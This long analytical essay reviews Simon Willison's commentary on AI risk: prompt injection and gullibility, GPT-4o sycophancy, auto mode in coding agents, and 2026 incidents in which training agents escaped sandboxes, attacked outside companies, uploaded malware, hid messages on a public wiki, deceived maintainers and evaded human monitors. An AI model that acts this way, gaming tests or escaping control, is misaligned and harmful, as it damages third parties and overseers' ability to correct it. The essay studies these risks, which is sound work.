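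In January 2025, when he doubted that agents would take off, Willison gave the example of an assistant with a credit card. He wanted to be confident that it wouldn't "hit 'buy' on the first website" claiming to have the best bargains. Suppose someone asks such an assistant to find a cheap kettle, and it pays after reading a page that falsely advertises the lowest price in the country. The shop has misled it without hacking anything, by making a claim that a careful shopper would have checked.

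Prompt injection exploits the same weakness, but it uses instructions instead of false claims, so it changes what the assistant is trying to do rather than what it takes to be true. An LLM receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page as one sequence of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give the user priority, which makes the model more likely to treat the page only as information but doesn't guarantee it.

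The Opus 4 report put numbers on the problem. Anthropic used around 600 scenarios in which material such as pop-ups or hidden text tried to divert the model. In the tests where the model operated a computer, Opus 4 resisted 71% of attacks by itself and 89% with added safeguards. Without safeguards, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 did slightly better, at 74%, so a more capable model was not automatically a less gullible one. Willison's view that even 99% is a failing grade looks harsh until one remembers that attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 11% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

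1 − 0.89¹⁰ ≈ 69%.

If a model resisted 99% of attacks, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so this figure is only a guide, but it shows why a rate that would be excellent for answering questions is poor for security. Willison therefore advises people to limit what a deceived agent could do. He warns against what he calls the lethal trifecta: giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world.

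Microsoft researchers later ran something close to the credit-card example. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which some agents shopped for customers and others represented invented businesses, such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. Every model they tested strongly favored the first offer it received, which made a fast reply worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as better quality. Willison feared this outcome, but the cause here may be different, since an agent can take the first offer without believing anything false if it doesn't wait to compare others.

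A BBC reporter tested more directly what chatbots would believe by publishing a web page in which he boasted of his talent for eating hot dogs. Futurism reported that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the claim within a day, while Claude was not fooled. The chatbots sometimes noted that it might be a joke, so he added a line saying that it was not satire, after which they seemed to accept the claim. Such errors matter more as companies let AI spend money. According to Futurism's *ChatGPT Caught Recommending Scam Products*, customers can now buy things inside ChatGPT, and Amazon's assistant can buy a product automatically when the price drops, although most people still use chatbots only for recommendations.

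FutureSearch considers Claude Opus 4.6 less gullible than earlier models, but the company's *AI takes people at their word* describes forecasts in which the model still took public statements at face value. President Trump cut off diplomatic contact with Venezuela on October 6, 2025. Using only information from that month, the model gave a 10% chance that either government would confirm direct contact by the end of the year. Trump telephoned Venezuela's president on November 21. Events with a 10% chance do happen, so this miss alone proves little, but expert reviewers found that treating a negotiating position as a settled intention was among the model's main strategic errors. In another case, it gave a 3% chance of talks between Israel and Lebanon after a politician declared that the effort had "collapsed", although its own notes cited an article about a push for those talks.

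In 2023 Willison suspected that nobody could fully solve gullibility without AGI. That may be true, but human assistants fall for scams too, and employers still give them company credit cards, with spending limits and someone to check the receipts. An agent that can be fooled can still be useful if its mistakes are rare and do little enough damage for its owner to bear. The trifecta warning is about limiting that damage.

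### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth. It can look like gullibility, because both lead a model to go along with something false, but a gullible model trusts text whoever wrote it, while a sycophantic one favors what its user wants to hear. An assistant is gullible if it believes a dishonest shop, and sycophantic if it praises its user's plan to spend the rent money on shopping. Better fact-checking wouldn't prevent the praise. Willison came across the term in April 2023, two years before it was in the news, in a survey by the AI researcher Sam Bowman. He called it one of his two favorite new pieces of AI terminology.

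OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. Users were soon posting examples of absurd praise. Willison's favorite came from a Reddit user who had proposed selling excrement on a stick. ChatGPT called the idea "genius" and, the user reported, advised investing $30,000. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous model, which took about a day.

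Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had "found an antidote". Willison asked whether anyone had copies of the prompt from before and after the fix. Pliny, a well-known hacker, had both, and Willison (2025) published the differences on April 29 in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt, which Willison said "caused the sycophancy", included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one included instructions to be direct and avoid "sycophantic flattery".

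OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the same day. It said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had ended up with answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Willison found this "relatively thin". The explanation didn't mention the line about vibes, and on April 30 Willison wrote that "in the absence of a denial I've decided to believe that's what happened".

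OpenAI soon confirmed that the phrase was not the cause, and Willison added a correction noting that, according to other observers, it had been in the prompt for much longer. On May 2 he told readers that the new prompt had been a temporary fix while OpenAI replaced the model. The newsletter Interconnects pointed out that OpenAI had changed the model as well as the prompt.

McLaughlin's statement had made Willison's reading reasonable, but the comparison could never have confirmed it. The comparison showed what OpenAI changed to reduce the flattery. To learn what had changed just before the flattery began, Willison needed the prompt from before April 24. An instruction not to flatter can also reduce flattery whatever is causing it. A proper test would have run both the old and new models with both the old and new prompts. If the new model flattered users under both prompts and the old one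 under neither, the training was at fault. Only OpenAI could easily have done this, since outsiders couldn't restore the old model. Willison's word "caused" was too strong for what he knew, but he was open about his guess and corrected it within days.

### What OpenAI's tests missed

The second explanation, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the training. The company gives the model a prompt, scores its responses with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, had together weakened the main signal that was limiting sycophancy.

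A small change in the weights given to training signals can push a model towards flattery. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 70% of the total and user approval for 30%, the honest answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to favour it.

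Willison was surprised that this appeared to be the first time OpenAI had used the thumbs data in this way. He may have misread OpenAI, because its first explanation described such feedback as a normal part of training, and its second called the new signal "additional". He had also been suspicious of ChatGPT's memory, which lets earlier conversations influence later ones. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

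OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behavior had generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. A small number of users who tried the update also seemed to like it. That trial was badly suited to catching the problem because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause it, and a model that had learned to win approval would naturally do well on them. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone, but they didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

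Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the testers' impressions. He was delighted with the second explanation and compared it to a good report on a service outage. He also welcomed OpenAI's promises to publish fuller release notes and to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't paid enough attention to how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Willison shared this concern. He told *Fortune* that it was like having "a digital yes-man available 24/7", and that people might make important decisions based on advice meant only to make them feel good. Goldman's *Fortune* article, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, also quoted two experts who expected no quick fix. One, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, warned that a company that trains a model not to flatter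 may teach it not to flatter only when "it'll be obvious".

Sycophancy was still a problem a year later. On May 3, 2026, Willison quoted figures from Anthropic's study of people who ask Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude would push back, hold its position when challenged and keep its praise in proportion. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and a classifier is most likely to miss the subtle flattery that Adler described, so the true rates could be higher. The figures also don't show whether Claude is better or worse than its rivals. The recent evidence about ChatGPT is more anecdotal. In October 2026 Willison quoted Jason Koebler, a journalist at the technology site 404 Media, who said that ChatGPT was increasingly telling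 people with ordinary technical problems that they had discovered something newsworthy and should contact his publication.

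## Near-term harms and the risk from advanced AI

Many of the harms Willison writes about fall on bystanders. For example, when ChatGPT tells people with ordinary technical problems to contact 404 Media, the site's journalists have to deal with them.

Slop wastes other people's time, because a model can write in seconds what someone else needs minutes to read. Open-source maintainers are vulnerable because anyone can send them a pull request (PR, a proposed code change), which they have to read before rejecting. On November 9, 2026, Willison advised contributors, under a title beginning *Hide your slop PR descriptions*, to put AI-written explanations in a section that stays collapsed until the maintainer clicks on it.

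Some agents do worse than waste a maintainer's time. In February 2026 Willison linked to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a post on The Shamblog by Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library Matplotlib. Shambaugh thinks the agent probably attacked him without a human telling it to. It ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people start an agent and check on it a week later. He points out that no company can shut all these agents down. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, treats the case as a warning about agents that work without human oversight. In August Willison (2026) quoted another OpenClaw agent, which had discovered that a gym's website let anyone cancel other people's reservations. It tried this on the first person on a waiting list and reported that its user had moved from fourth to third.

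Crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, impose a similar burden. The administrators of the Linux kernel's code archive dedicate 14 processor cores to preparing pages for them, and Willison worries about what crawlers will do to sites that run Datasette. He also wrote in July 2026 that an agent should never be the "directly responsible individual" for a project, because only humans can take accountability. On the podcast *Screaming in the Cloud* in 2025, he said he was happy for amateur programmers to run AI-written code they hadn't read if they could hurt only themselves, but called it "really irresponsible" once it could hurt others.

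### Lost work

In January 2026, Willison (2026) predicted that within three years programmers would know whether the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase total use of it, had saved their careers. He said that as code became cheaper to produce, programmers might have to live on a tenth of their incomes, or demand for software might grow tenfold and make their skills more valuable. He hoped for the second outcome and felt that things were going that way.

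His figures make the hopeful case look harder than he suggests. If each programmer can produce ten times as much software, demand has to grow tenfold to keep the same number of them in work, and by more than that for programmers to benefit.

Willison has become less afraid for his own job, because he keeps finding that he needs his 25 years of experience to direct the tools well. That is less reassuring for newer programmers, and he takes other programmers' fears seriously. In February 2026 he wrote about "Deep Blue", a name coined on *Oxide and Friends* for the dread many developers feel as AI moves into their work, and called it "a very real issue". In July he quoted Josh W. Comeau, who sells programming courses and whose latest course was on track to sell about a third as many copies as usual. Comeau mostly blames AI, because people doubt that programming jobs will last, and those who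 still want to learn can get free tutoring from models trained on work like his.

### The Challenger prediction

In January 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger even though hot gas had damaged the seals in shuttle booster rockets on earlier flights. Those flights had landed safely, so managers had come to treat the damage as acceptable. This time a seal failed and all seven people on board died. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process normalization of deviance, in which an organization grows used to unsafe practices because nothing has gone wrong yet.

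Willison took the idea from an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who had applied it to AI. In January 2026 Willison predicted "a Challenger disaster" in the security of coding agents within a year. He said that many people, himself included, let these agents do almost anything on their computers and conclude that it's fine each time nothing bad happens. The worst case he could imagine was a prompt-injection worm that takes over a programmer's agent and copies itself into the software packages the programmer publishes, reaching everyone who installs them.

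He then admitted that he makes a prediction like this every six months and that "every six months it doesn't happen". In mid-2025, for instance, he had said on *Screaming in the Cloud* that he was "very confident" of a headline-grabbing breach within six months. He thought attackers had held off until then because few people had connected agents to anything worth stealing.

Willison's failed forecasts should count somewhat against him. If a major breach had a 50% chance of happening in any six months, the chance of four such periods in a row without one would be 1 in 16. But normalization of deviance predicts a quiet period before the disaster, so the theory is hard to refute by waiting. The failed forecasts are stronger evidence that Willison expected a breach too soon than that the practice is safe.

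In August 2026 Willison looked at evidence that might prove him wrong, as Anthropic was making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. In auto mode, software judges which actions are safe instead of asking the user to approve each one. Anthropic had put a clearly dangerous command in front of 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of such commands. An outside firm also made 720 prompt-injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none worked. Willison accepted that auto mode was better than asking tired humans to click "OK", and said he "would dearly like to be proved wrong", but he still wanted more independent tests. He didn't see how auto mode could catch a malicious package whose instructions ask the agent to download some files with a data-stealing tool before running the package's tests.

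His caution is reasonable. By a statistical rule of thumb, the true success rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ 720, or 0.4%, even after no successes in 720 independent attempts. But the attempts came from only 72 scenarios. If attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the limit is closer to 3 ÷ 72, or 4%. A real attacker would also invent new scenarios.

### AGI as an economic disaster

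Willison's main statement on AGI is one of his January 2025 forecasts. He complained that people keep redefining the term, and cited a report that Microsoft and OpenAI now defined it as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. He used it to mean AI that can do almost any job now reserved for a human. If such AI existed by 2031, he expected "extraordinarily bad economic outcomes and mass civil unrest". Sam Altman had backed experiments with a universal basic income, but Willison couldn't see a country without universal healthcare managing to provide one.

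This forecast is conditional on AGI arriving, and he gave no probability for that. He also said he had almost no confidence in his ability to predict the future. In the scenario, AI stays under human control, and the harm comes from an economy that no longer needs most people's work. In his utopia, tools instead help people take on more ambitious projects, and he would welcome any version of AGI that led there.

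He was more direct about AGI on *Screaming in the Cloud*, where he said he was "basically hoping that doesn't happen" and compared a world of obsolete humans to the film *WALL-E*, in which people drift about in floating chairs. He also thought the people best equipped to judge whether AGI was coming couldn't be trusted, because they worked for labs whose valuations depended on it. The episode's description, which Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, lists "AGI skepticism" among the topics, but he expressed more skepticism about the forecasters, and about why anyone would want AGI, than about whether it is possible.

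Willison returned to the problem of trust in January 2026, when Bryan Cantrill, a host of *Oxide and Friends*, predicted that an AI company would publish a paper promising prosperity for all. Willison said that Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, were always publishing such essays and that "nobody believes a word they say". He thought the companies would need someone more credible, and proposed Barack Obama and then the Pope.

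In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI. In *Notes on Pope Leo XIV’s encyclical on AI* (2026), Willison called it some of the clearest writing he had seen on the ethics of bringing AI into society. He highlighted passages on how little developers understand their models, chatbots that imitate affection, energy use, automated decisions about jobs and credit, human accountability, and the power of those who own the data, but none on AI taking control from people.

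These choices suggest that Willison cares more about harms already under way, but that is an inference. He doesn't argue in any of these statements that extinction is unlikely or that worrying about it is a mistake. As a developer who tries out new models for a living, he may simply prefer to write about things he can test.

### What he relays about extinction

On September 14, Willison (2026) linked to *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill's essay responding to Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee. Coxon had confirmed that many of the company's researchers believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Cantrill calls such claims "ghoulish" and says that people who ask how it would happen get vague extrapolation. Coxon mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure and extinction-level bioweapons but explained neither, and he is not an expert on them. Cantrill, who once caused needless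 panic among less technical people himself, argues that experts should be most careful when they raise an alarm because the public trusts them.

Willison summarized the essay and pointed readers to a podcast episode where he had been a guest and Cantrill had asked for a biologist's opinion on bioweapons. He did not say that Cantrill was right. A week earlier he had quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who thinks that defense against dangerous AI is the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly, but that racing ahead "at all costs" is absurd given the stakes. The views Willison quotes conflict, so they can't all be read as his own.

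He came closest to a view of his own on August 2, when he wrote about *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28. In it, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worry that AI now helps to build AI, so each model can speed up work on the next, while any company that stops to check what it has made falls behind its competitors.

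Willison listed some reasons to take this seriously. Claude Code was producing 80% of Anthropic's code, an OpenAI model had cut the company's serving costs by 20%, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had designed a chip. "You can see why people are taking that risk more seriously right now," he concluded. The risk he meant was progress too fast to manage, not extinction, and he called other people's concern understandable without saying he shared it. Even so, a year earlier he had said that lab employees couldn't be trusted to judge how likely AGI was. His argument about incentives is also weaker against this letter than against promises of prosperity. A warning can make a product sound powerful, but people whose shares depend on rapid progress have an obvious reason not to ask for the means to slow it.

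Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, went much further in November 2026. Forbes Australia reported that he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His worry starts with training, which rewards a model for scoring well. That is not quite the same as doing what people want, and a capable model can learn to exploit the difference. It may also learn to behave well when it expects to be checked, which would make tests less informative as models improve. Meanwhile, companies are giving models more access and more of the work, including research on the next models. If the models then pursue goals of their own, people may find out too late to take control back. This could happen without the models hating anyone, if they treat human oversight as an obstacle to their score.

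### The attacks of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies discovered that their agents had been attacking outsiders. Willison covered so many of these cases that he created a tag for them, "accidental-cyberattacks".

The break-in at Hugging Face began with a training run that OpenAI started on May 7. The agents left one another messages in file names on an internal server. In July they escaped through an unknown flaw in the program that fetched software packages for them, set up a base on another company's machines and spent five days attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 of their actions from its logs, according to the law firm Steptoe. OpenAI learned that it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been canceled. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026)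 called this his favorite detail. He had thought the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test, but METR's investigation in August found that they mostly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude had broken into real organizations in six of 141,006 test runs, the earliest in April. Because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, Anthropic had wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. In one case Claude uploaded malware to the main public library of Python packages, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour before automated scanners had it removed. Meta disclosed a similar break-in days later, and Willison joked that Google "really needs to catch up".

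The UK's AI Security Institute ran its tests between July 25 and 28. In 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, it found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. The agent that faked a supportive review of its own malicious code also sent deceptive emails to the project's maintainers and left a message falsely telling the next AI agent that someone had approved the code. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that AI companies use to block hacking. Willison was surprised by the open access, and said that with the filters off as well, the attacks were "entirely unsurprising" to him.

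That explains how the agents reached real targets, but not why one of them was willing to deceive the people it found there. The filters are separate from the model, so removing them only reveals what the model was already willing to do. But the institute had given the agents a hacking task, and the institute is unsure how far they recognized that their targets were real. Claude had been told outright that nothing was real. A model that attacks a real company under that impression is mistaken about its situation, so the attack is poor evidence that its goals are bad.

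The wiki case is harder to explain this way, because those agents were doing web research. In *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), Willison treats it mainly as a design flaw. OpenAI's network let the agents read web pages but blocked most requests that send data. Some wikis built on decades-old software accept edits through requests meant only for reading, so the agents could post there. They used a dormant German programming wiki to share answers to timed tasks and made about 13,000 edits in a week. When a moderator started deleting pages in alphabetical order, the agents made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ".

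Fortune (2026) reported that the agents also exchanged tips on cheating and on hiding their behavior from human monitors, and tried to continue after they were caught. Agents that believed they were in a simulation, or that the wiki was theirs to use, would have had little reason to hide. This is a mild form of the behavior Christiano's argument predicts, but it doesn't show that the agents had any goal beyond finishing their tasks. The writer Cal Newport mocks the more dramatic interpretations in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, blaming commentators "long primed by Rationalist narratives" about AI breaking free.

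Willison's account of the Hugging Face attack is surprisingly close to Christiano's. On August 8 Willison suggested that the key fact was that the attack happened during training. He said OpenAI was rewarding the model for reaching a goal by any steps necessary, and that developers add safety behaviors "much later in the process", so nothing held the agents back. He also said he knew little about how this training works in practice. If he is right, he and Christiano agree about what the first stage of training produces, and disagree, if at all, about whether the later stage removes the tendency or teaches the model to conceal it. His explanation would apply to most of the incidents in the UK tests, which involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, only if that model had also missed its safety training.

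### Would better engineering be enough?

After reading Hugging Face's report, Willison concluded that the best models, without guardrails, "will find an exploit if there is one to be found", and that the whole software industry had to improve its security. He resolved to work harder on running agents without access to anything they could use to cause harm. A major advantage of this approach is that a secure sandbox contains a model whatever its goals are.

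But his conclusion also shows how difficult this will be. If the best models find every exploit, a sandbox protects people only when it has no flaws. The agents that companies sell also need access to code, email and money to do useful work. At some point, companies have to rely on a model not to attempt an attack.

Researchers could test this by giving a fully trained model a task that it can finish only by breaking into a realistic decoy system, and telling it that the system belongs to someone else and is off limits. If models reliably stopped and admitted failure, even when they thought nobody was watching, the attacks of 2026 would look mostly like badly run tests. If models broke in anyway, better sandboxes would contain the problem without solving it.

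Engineering also depends on companies admitting their failures. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it quiet, and that some people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. Willison said a cover-up made "absolutely no sense" when the evidence was on public websites, but nobody had publicly connected that evidence to OpenAI until outside researchers went looking for it months later. Within days, Willison called a report of another undisclosed attack by OpenAI's agents, on the Ruby package library, a "bombshell". Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers finding more sites. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI said the industry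 had no clear standard for reporting such behavior and that the company was drafting one.

Cantrill's demand for a mechanism is fair, and the jump from these incidents to a takeover is still large. Agents would have to keep themselves running, obtain computing power and resist people trying to stop them. Activity on the German wiki fell to zero in June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down. But hacking was one of the two dangers Coxon named, and agents have already broken into companies. Experts on bioweapons or power grids can say what an attack would require, but not what AI will be able to do in three years. Willison finds forecasting AI several years ahead "completely absurd", and in May he judged that his January predictions "weren't nearly ambitious enough". That record gives equally good reason to doubt any precise date, including Christiano's, and not to assume that there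 is plenty of time.

Some critics think talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Willison doesn't make that argument in his comments on Cantrill or the open letters, and the events of 2026 give it little support. Tighter sandboxes, prompt disclosure and a named person responsible for each agent would help both open-source maintainers and people worried about an AI takeover. Slower development would also give programmers more time to adapt.

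The two concerns do conflict over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In January 2024, in *Open Source LLMs with Simon Willison*, Willison (2024) dismissed as "very poorly considered" an op-ed that called these models "uniquely dangerous" and wanted them regulated. In August 2026 he covered a July letter from 235 companies, which argued that open-weight models let outsiders find flaws and keep power from concentrating in a few firms. He thought it was reasonable for the companies to try to prevent a ban. Amodei replied by warning of cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments, but denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban. Willison values models that no company can take away from him. Someone who expects an AI takeover within three years would consider such models dangerous for the same reason, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded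 it.
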